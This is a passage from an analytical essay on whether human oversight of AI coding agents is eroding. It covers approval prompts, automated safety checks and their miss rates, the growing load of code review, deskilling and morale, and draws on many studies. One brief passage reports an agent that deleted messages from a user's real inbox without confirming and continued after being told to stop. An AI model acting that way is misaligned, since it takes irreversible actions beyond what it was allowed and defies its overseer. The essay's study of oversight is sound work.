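The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. This probably made them less careful than they would be at work. In Salerno's survey, 82% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But the commands in the experiment should have been easier to catch than an agent's real mistakes, which can look like sensible steps. The commands were clearly dangerous, and the testers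 knew that someone was evaluating them.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands (their false alarm rate), so readers can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. If they rejected 3% of safe commands, their sensitivity, d′, would be about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing. If they rejected 13.6%, d′ would be zero, the same as rejecting commands at random.

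The false alarm rate for the automated check comes from separate tests that Anthropic described earlier. In those tests, an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff's work and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic warned at the time that the check was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

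The company had a commercial reason to publish the experiment, which appeared in an announcement that the automated check would become the default for many customers. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious they were. A gap of 75 percentage points is too large to be luck, but the catch rate could be very different for programmers protecting their own work.

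The same announcement compares real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which kind of approval to use. People may keep manual approval on for their riskiest work, and those sessions would contain more harm even if people checked carefully. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

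People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of the 18 actions that an AI agent proposed during a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and mistakenly blocked 5.9% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

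Yan described each action in plain language, including the money, data or people involved. Participants seemed to use this information. Only 21% approved a public post saying the user was travelling, while 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. But 39% of the actions were unwanted, far more than at work, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. The higher catch rate could therefore come from clearer prompts, more frequent problems or a shorter session.

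Another 44 participants in Yan's study saw only ten prompts, because a model had already approved eight of the actions. The ten included all seven unwanted actions, and these participants blocked 53.9% of those, a slightly smaller share than the people who saw every prompt. Having fewer prompts did not noticeably improve their judgement, at least in a study where nobody had many to answer.

### Why users approve commands but reject plans

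Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Anthropic treats the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible, because a plan is usually easier to read than a command and affects more of the work.

But people can also reject a plan over taste. A programmer may want a simpler design, or may have thought of something to add after seeing the plan. Rejecting it is then a normal way to give instructions, and wastes little work because the agent has not written any code yet. Programmers have less reason to reject an individual command on these grounds, since it usually follows from a plan they have already accepted.

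*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers that fits this second explanation. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer requested (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

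Rejection rates do not show whether people check plans more closely than commands, because they do not show which plans and commands were bad. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, users who reject 3% of commands turn down 30 in every 1,000, and at most one of those is dangerous. A researcher could test how closely people check by planting equally serious errors in plans and commands and comparing how often people catch them.

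People who approve commands quickly may still be supervising. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic research in which new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. Wu and colleagues cite the same research to show that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

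Someone watching an agent can catch it building the wrong feature, but may be too late to stop an irreversible action. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without asking, and continued after the researcher told it to stop.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers who read an agent's code closely also read its approval prompts more closely than other developers do. They asked how often developers approved seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance.

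Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review more closely either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents is unlikely to make developers careless, so some other difference between the groups, such as the kind of work they do, may explain the gap.

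Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. These developers may be more careful in general. Approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can be reasonable, so these figures describe developers' habits and don't measure how often they made mistakes.

### Twice as much code to review

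Programmers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can review before they are added to the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year.

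They got there in about ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because the company also had more developers, its total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the typical one grew from 35 to 61 lines.

The company coped by leaving more of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total number of pull requests tripled, these percentages alone don't show how much the counts changed. To show the counts, the table assumes 100 pull requests before the increase and applies the reported shares.

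| Human review | Before | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, so they had not stopped reviewing. But about nine times as many pull requests received no human review, and about three times as many were approved without comment. Some reviewers who approved without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, so the records cannot show how many approved without properly reading it.

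### What a steady revert rate can hide

He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers reverted, or undid. That share might have risen if less human review had let through many more serious errors. They treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reverts miss many problems.

The share of changes that developers revert depends on how many are flawed, how many flaws reviewers catch and how often someone later notices the rest:

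revert rate = share flawed × share that reviewers miss × share later noticed and reverted

Very different situations can therefore produce the same revert rate, as these invented figures show.

| | Flawed changes | Caught in review | Missed flaws later reverted | Flaws that get through | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 10% | 60% | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Better code, weaker review | 5% | 20% | 50% | 4% | 2% |
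| Same code, weaker review, fewer people who know the code | 10% | 20% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

In the last case, twice as many flaws get through, but the revert rate stays the same because people who have read less of the code notice fewer of its problems. Automated reviewers may also have caught errors that people no longer looked for, so the company's overall checking could have stayed as good even if human checking got worse.

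Developers also often repair a flaw with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At the usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had risen 2.6-fold, more than the 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but could not trace which change had caused which bug. Some problems, such as hard-to-maintain code, may take longer to appear than the study lasted.

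Figures from a larger group of companies look much worse. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, showing that incidents per pull request more than tripled as teams moved from low to high AI use. The comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in those teams, so it is a reason to look at more than reverts but not a reliable estimate of the harm.

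### Do reviewers look harder at AI's code?

In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted pull requests written by AI less than those written by people, but they used a similar range of checks on both.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether distrust changes how people read code. They had 32 software practitioners review four short files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones between participants. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at complex code when it had the label. Their eyes jumped about the same distance between points with or without the label, although these jumps tend to be shorter when people read in detail. The researchers had planted faults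 in the code but did not measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped them find more.

Records of real reviews also suggest that AI-written code takes longer to review. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final decision than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and drew about 9% more human comments. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) likewise found slightly more discussion and longer waits. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code. But a pull request can wait for days because its reviewer is busy, so a longer review doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer spent more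 time reading.

These results also leave out pull requests that nobody discussed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub had no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing on the rest. When people took part, they were often giving the agent further instructions, so counting human comments would overstate how much independent checking they did.

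*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted pull requests made jointly by a person and an AI had no outside review or comment. The simpler explanation, which the study suggests, is that many of these changes were easy. Other contributors may instead have assumed that the person had already checked the work, as in the experiments on social loafing. Both studies covered open-source projects, where volunteers often do the reviewing, so companies may have very different rates.

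### Reviewers' own accounts

Agents reduced the workload for 83% of the developers in Wu's survey and made coding more enjoyable for 72%. Yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and they most often named understanding and reviewing code they had not written. About half had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

Sixty-nine percent also said that line-by-line review was too slow for the amount of code agents produce. Half said they sometimes let through code they only partly understood, because rewriting it would have taken too long, and 46% feared being blamed for code that they could not fully follow or that no longer felt like their own work. One developer wrote that the AI added more work than it saved, but "we are very pressured to use it".

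About a quarter of respondents said that agents had made coding more enjoyable but had also reduced their satisfaction with the work. Asking developers only whether they like the tools would not reveal this.

Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to say that agents had reduced their satisfaction (a correlation of 0.34) and to report approving code they did not fully understand (0.24). Both correlations are modest and come from self-reports in one survey. Demanding supervision may lead developers to approve code they do not understand, but approving such code could also make the next review harder.

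## Losing the skills that checking requires

A developer who approves code without fully understanding it misses a chance to practise the skill they will need for the next review. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in factories and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, but the automation removes the practice people need to do so.

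Experienced operators can bring a chemical process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. An operator who has only monitored the process for years may have lost this skill. They would also have to take over when something unusual had gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Diagnosing the fault is also hard, because people struggle to recall knowledge they rarely use.

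Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never gain those skills. Losing a skill and never acquiring it are separate problems. *AI as Teammate*, a 2026 paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill someone once had. An employer can detect that loss by comparing the person's performance with their earlier results, and renewed practice may reverse it. Newcomers who never learned the skill have no earlier, better results for comparison, and they may be getting less mentoring from senior colleagues.

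### Learning a new tool with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the second problem in a randomised trial run through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They recruited 52 software developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each developer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

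The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 SD. (The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be chance. The score gap was widest on debugging questions, where people had to find and explain errors, the task closest to oversight. The group without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, which probably taught them how to debug.

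Learning varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
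| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people who had no AI. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Curious or capable developers may ask more questions, while those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have been struggling from the start. People also took the quiz right after the tasks, so it can't show what they remembered months later.

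### Knowing the code well enough to check it

Quiz scores don't measure the share of errors people catch. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured that directly in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. They had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one small program by hand and another with an AI chatbot. They then planted four errors in each program and asked participants to find them. Participants also searched for five errors in a program they had never seen.

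| Program | Errors found | Time spent searching | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Made with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

AI saved about ten minutes of programming, which more than makes up for an extra 30 seconds of searching. The lower catch rate may matter more. Yet 18 of the 33 people who rated their understanding gave both of their programs the same rating, so many may not have noticed a difference.

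Memory explains part of the result. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code made with AI. Memory would not help with an AI's own mistakes, because there would be no correct version to remember. The last row is probably the closest match to a developer reviewing code that an agent wrote unattended.

These participants lacked knowledge of a particular program, as even a highly skilled developer can. Bainbridge described something similar in control rooms, where manual operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

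An employer may not be able to tell from finished work who has the knowledge needed to check it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computing students built a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Agent users built better games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Among agent users, students with weak programming knowledge produced code as accurate as stronger students' code but understood it less well.

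### Doctors before and after AI

There is much less evidence that experienced professionals lose skills they already had. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The clinics switched it on only on certain days, so the same 19 doctors still did some examinations without it. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

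In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5).

These rates are the share of all patients in whom doctors found an adenoma. Nobody knows how many patients had one, so we can't tell what share of those cases the doctors caught. If 40% of the earlier patients had an adenoma, the doctors caught 71% of those cases. If only 31.5% of the later patients had one, doctors who were just as good would have found adenomas in 22.4% of patients, which is the rate in the study.

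Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. But Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the records don't show, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study has no data on how long they looked. The clinic with the highest detection rate at the start, 39.7%, also had the largest drop, which could happen if its early rate was high partly by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

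Examinations with AI in the same period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI looks better in trials than it should because the doctors it is compared with have become worse. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Following similar clinics without AI over the same months would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

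### A trial in Norway

The main later test found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

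| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors had clearly different results afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher, so a drop in odds as large as the 31% in Poland looks unlikely.

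The Norwegian trial tested doctors after AI had been removed, while the doctors in the Polish study were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be temporary. If so, it would look more like complacency than lost skill. Doctors who are used to having help may look less carefully on days without it, then become careful again once they know it isn't coming back. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

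### Gaining skill through AI

AI can also give people more or better practice. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and those who already found many adenomas improved faster. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, so AI may not have caused the improvement.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that the study links to AI was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those connected to elite competition teams. Among newer users who reached a major university contest, a larger shift towards that style was associated with better performance without AI. This may be because the contest selected people who used AI to supplement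 their practice rather than replace it.

People can use AI to practise checking. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students who worked with deliberately faulty AI code reported practising how to read, trace and repair it. Reviewers need these skills, but the students' reports do not show how much they improved at finding errors.

### When skill and morale move apart

Competence is one of the three needs in self-determination theory, so losing skill could lower both morale and the quality of checking. Bainbridge called monitoring without practice "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, and noted that skill is also a large part of a worker's status.

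The effect on meaning may be small, however, because competence was the least strongly linked to meaningfulness of the three needs in Nikolova and Cnossen's European data. People can also understand less of their work without minding. Both groups in Shen and Tamkin's trial enjoyed the tasks, although the AI group learned less. The students in Balepur's study generally preferred the agent, even though they reported understanding their code less well.

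Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 professional writers in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*. Writers who saw AI mainly as a collaborator were more satisfied but did less to maintain their skills, while those who saw it mainly as a rival did more to maintain them but were less satisfied and under greater strain. Because these findings come from a single survey, they can't show whether the attitudes caused the differences.

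Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured performance and willingness to keep trying in the same people. In their second experiment, 585 people solved fraction problems with or without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 71% and skipped 10%, while the others solved 77% and skipped 7%. The difference in skipping could be due to chance.

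The harm was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%, whereas those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. Compared with people who never had AI, those who asked for answers solved 12 percentage points fewer and skipped 6 points more. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, the extra skipping would explain only half the gap. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so the rest probably reflects missed practice or less effort on the problems they attempted.

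None of these studies measured both how meaningful people found their work and how many of an AI's errors they caught, let alone over the months or years in which a skill might fade.

### When machines do the checking too

Some skills may stop mattering if machines also check the work. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because an AI can easily correct mistakes in syntax, the exact wording that a programming language requires. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people with AI are often more capable than they were before, even if they may be less capable without it. When the AI is always available, how well the person and AI perform together matters most. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, people added almost nothing to the automated check.

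This argument is weaker when the automated check fails. Bainbridge asked who would notice if an alarm system stopped working properly, since operators stop watching a system that has worked well for a long time. Adding a second alarm raises the same question about that alarm. Finding out what an automated check misses also requires people who can recognise a correct answer without its help. If a firm no longer employs anyone who can, it may see few reported errors and wrongly conclude that the check is working.

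Human skill is also more useful when it differs from the machine's. If an automated check catches 90% of errors and a person catches half of the rest, 5% get through instead of 10%. A person who finds only what the machine already finds would leave the figure at 10%. A laboratory like the X-ray facility could therefore protect its scientists' judgement and let their skill at finding faults in code and logs decline, since its agents already catch many of those faults.

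People may not be able to keep their judgement after they stop doing the underlying work. Bainbridge thought that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

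## Does lower morale make people worse at checking?

AI weakens oversight through low morale only if it changes the job in a way that lowers morale, and people with lower morale then catch fewer of the AI's errors. The second condition may not hold, because someone who finds a job dull and pointless may still check an AI's work carefully, out of professional pride or because a mistake could hurt somebody.

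In some studies, robots, monitoring by AI and copying from an AI's draft all made work seem less meaningful, although surveys of whole populations found little change. Lower morale could make people worse at checking because they might put less effort into each check, keep quiet about problems they notice, be too tired to check well, or leave and take their experience with them.

In signal detection theory, fatigue and reduced effort would lower a reviewer's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell errors from correct work. Keeping quiet would raise the criterion, which is how much evidence a reviewer needs before reporting an error. If experienced reviewers leave, the team gets worse at checking even if each remaining reviewer checks as well as before.

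Morale and checking can also get worse together without one causing the other. When an AI agent becomes more reliable, its reviewer has less to do and may find the work duller. Errors also become rarer, and so easier to miss. A survey could then find that bored reviewers miss a larger share of errors, even if boredom didn't cause the misses. Experiments that change only the meaning of a task are better evidence of whether morale affects checking.

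### Less effort

*Man's search for meaning* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008) reports a letter-search experiment with 104 MIT students, who earned less for each new sheet and could stop whenever they liked. They completed an average of 9.0 sheets when the experimenter looked over each one and filed it. Ignoring the work discouraged students almost as much as destroying it. The average was 6.8 sheets when the experimenter put them on a pile without looking, and 6.3 when the experimenter shredded them immediately.

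A reviewer with a queue to clear usually can't choose to do fewer checks, so it matters more whether each check gets worse. Ariely and colleagues mainly measured how much work people did, and students whose work the experimenter ignored did less. But when they later examined the sheets from the first two groups, which included these students, they found no cheating.

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, measured both the quantity and the accuracy of people's work. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, to mark cells in medical images. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that they were helping cancer researchers find tumour cells, gave a second group no explanation, and told a third that their work would be discarded.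 None of the workers knew they were in an experiment.

| What workers heard about the task | Labelled at least one image | Labelled at least five | Cells marked accurately | Meaningfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helps cancer research | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% | 4.37 |
| No explanation | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% | 3.54 |
| The work will be discarded | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% | 3.44 |

Giving the work a good cause led more people to start and keep going, but it did not clearly make them more accurate. Telling people that their work would be discarded made little difference to how much they did, but it lowered their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points compared with giving no explanation. The table shows a gap of only 3.7 points because it counts every worker equally, while the 7.2 figure counts every image equally. Among the people told their work would be discarded, those who labelled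 many images were probably the least careful.

The discarded group may have worked carelessly because they knew that nobody would look at their work, which gave them no reason to click carefully, however they felt about the task. They rated it almost as meaningful as the group with no explanation did, which suggests that a sense of pointlessness was not the cause. But the ratings came only from people who finished the task, and those who found it most pointless may have left.

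The accuracy measure is also only a rough guide to oversight. A click counted only if it landed within two pixels of a cell's centre, so a worker could spot a cell but get no credit for it because of a hasty click. The measure did not count clicks where there was no cell, so it gives no false alarm rate.

People may also spend their effort on the more pleasant checks. Participants in the workshops by Faas and colleagues checked an AI's grading of student tests, and one approach they liked was to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. A reviewer who did this could work as hard as ever and still miss more errors in the tedious cases.

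### Keeping quiet

*The effect of challenge and hindrance stressors on safety behavior*, a review of research on stress and accidents, separates compliance with safety rules from participation in safety. Reviewing every AI output on time is compliance, while raising a doubt that no rule requires is closer to participation. A discouraged reviewer could keep reviewing on time but stop raising such doubts, and the usage logs would look the same.

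In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) describe how low morale might begin to affect checking. They followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant and wrote feedback on how it had behaved. The tutors called the work "tiring", "tedious" and "like a chore", and one reached the point of not wanting "to read it anymore". Most could not tell whether their feedback changed anything, which may have given them less reason to keep writing it. They also brought up the task less and less over the term.

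The study did not measure how many problems the tutors missed or left out. Measuring this would have been difficult because the tutors had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and "as the opposite" in another.

### Experienced people leaving

*Associations between burnout and career disengagement factors among general practitioners* surveyed 351 family doctors in England just before and during the start of the pandemic. One-third had a moderate or high intention to stop treating patients within five years. In BCG's survey, the share who intended to quit was nine percentage points higher among people with "brain fry" than among other workers. Both surveys measured intentions, and many people who think about leaving end up staying.

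How much worse a team gets at checking depends on who leaves and who replaces them. When the AI in Dratsch's study gave wrong advice, very experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time and inexperienced ones 19.8%. If a department had 100 very experienced radiologists and "brain fry" caused an extra nine to leave, in line with BCG's figures, replacing all nine with inexperienced ones would lower the department's average accuracy on such cases from 45.5% to 43.2%.

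That is a small drop for the whole team, but it could last for years while the beginners learn. It would be larger if the people who left were the ones everyone else asked for a second opinion.

### Fatigue

*Errors in Radiology* describes research by Krupinski and colleagues in which radiologists became worse at detecting fractures and lung nodules after a long working day. Ruutiainen and colleagues found that 29% of trainees' errors on 12-hour night shifts came in the last two hours. Those two hours are 17% of the shift, so they had about 1.7 times as many errors as they would have had if errors were spread evenly. Some of the increase could be due to more scans or harder cases in the early morning.

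This is good evidence that tired people miss more, but weaker evidence about morale. Demanding work can exhaust someone who loves the job, as Willison found when running several projects at once with AI. A firm could have reviewers with high morale who are too tired to check well.

### Burnt-out doctors and patient safety

Burnout combines exhaustion with detachment from the work, so research on burnout covers several of these possibilities. *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) combined 203 samples totaling 186,440 people from many industries. Workers with more burnout worked less safely, and more engaged workers worked more safely. Working safely includes following procedures and avoiding hazards, so the finding does not show how well either group would notice a machine's mistake.

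Medicine is a closer comparison, because doctors have to notice when something is wrong. *Associations of physician burnout with career engagement and quality of patient care* (Hodkinson, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 170 studies. Doctors with burnout were twice as likely as others to be involved in patient safety incidents, according to Healio's *Physicians experiencing burnout twice as likely to be involved in patient safety* (2022).

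Much of the research in this field relies on doctors to report their own errors. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* describes an analysis of 13 studies with 20,643 doctors. Doctors with burnout had 2.7 times the odds of reporting an error compared with those without it. Exhausted, self-critical people might make more errors, or they might remember and admit to more of them. BCG's survey on "brain fry" has the same weakness because it also relies on self-reports.

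The link between burnout and errors is much less consistent when someone other than the staff counts the errors. *Healthcare workers' sustainable employability in relation to quality of care*, a review of earlier reviews, describes two reviews that found more errors among staff with burnout when the staff reported the errors themselves, but not when researchers audited patients' charts. In *Effect of burnout among physicians on observed adverse patient outcomes*, Mangory, Ali and colleagues (2021) looked only for studies with observed outcomes and found 11. Four found a clear link with burnout, six found none and one had mixed results.

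In one of those studies, trained observers counted medication errors by junior doctors in three American children's hospitals. Doctors with burnout made about as many errors as their colleagues, but doctors with depression made 6.2 times as many. A two-year study of 31 French intensive care units also linked errors to symptoms of depression but not to burnout. Depression may therefore matter more than burnout, in which case it would be unwise to treat "morale" as a single cause.

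Several of the 11 studies were too small to rule out a link. Mangory and colleagues also note that studies tended to find a link when they measured burnout on a continuous or detailed scale, and tended not to when they split doctors into two groups. Such a split loses information because it treats a mildly tired doctor and an exhausted one as the same if both fall on the same side of the cutoff.

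Errors can also cause burnout. *Veterinarian burnout demographics and organizational impacts* notes that reporting a medical error was linked to burnout, which is easy to understand if the error harmed a patient. Following doctors over time can help show which came first. *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety* describes a study of 836 doctors in Japan, where those who were more exhausted at the start later reported errors at 2.3 times the rate of others. However, a chaotic hospital could have caused both the exhaustion and the errors.

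### Tasks that people think are pointless

Finding work meaningless could weaken oversight earlier, when people decide what to hand over to an AI and how closely to follow it. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, asked 202 US workers about 171 tasks from their own occupations. Workers rated how pointless each task felt by answering five questions based on David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", such as whether anything important would change if they stopped doing it.

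When a task felt one standard deviation more pointless, workers' wish to give it entirely to an AI was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale, and their rating of how much the AI would need their involvement was 0.22 points lower. For the tasks that felt most pointless, workers cared less about explanations and extreme precision, and preferred agents that were fast, simple and decisive.

Those preferences could let errors go unnoticed, because a task that feels pointless to the worker can still matter to someone else. Workers rated processing loan applications and preparing, drafting and reviewing legal documents among the most pointless tasks. A bank employee may see a loan application as one more form, but a mistake could keep the applicant from getting a house.

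Suppose an agent produces 1,000 documents for each of two tasks, each set contains 20 errors, and a worker catches 80% of the errors in the documents they read.

| Task | Share of documents read | Errors found | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels worthwhile | One in two | 8 | 12 |
| Feels pointless | One in eight | 2 | 18 |

In the firm's records, the agent would look four times as reliable at the pointless task, although it makes just as many errors there. A manager might then decide that the task needs even less checking. Ghia and colleagues suggest that frequent overrides could reveal trouble in tasks that people expected to need little involvement. But people only override outputs they look at, so an agent that nobody checks would have no overrides, just like one that makes no errors.

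The survey measured opinions, not errors. Its question asked how much collaboration a task would need, which could mean giving instructions as well as checking the result. Workers may also be right, since an AI may do routine tasks more reliably than tasks that require judgement.

### When good morale does not help

Motivated people miss errors too, as the circuit-board inspectors in Cymek's experiment did. Rare errors are also easy to miss, and raising a reviewer's morale would not make those errors more common.

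The data-labelling experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that liking the AI could make people worse at checking its work. A tool that takes over tedious work may improve morale but also lead people to trust it too much.

Worried people may check more. Mangory and colleagues describe a study of 835 Danish family doctors in which more anxious doctors ordered more prostate cancer tests for healthy men. Burnout made no such difference in that study, but in an Israeli study, doctors with more burnout referred more patients for tests and to specialists. In signal detection terms, these doctors may have had a lower criterion, which could catch more disease but would also put more healthy people through unnecessary tests.

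In a study of 54 first-year hospital doctors in the United States, those with burnout made fewer medication errors than their colleagues. The difference could be due to chance, since the sample was small, or conscientious people may both make fewer errors and burn out more. Either way, a manager can't assume that the least happy reviewers are the least careful.

### Morale and accuracy in the same experiment

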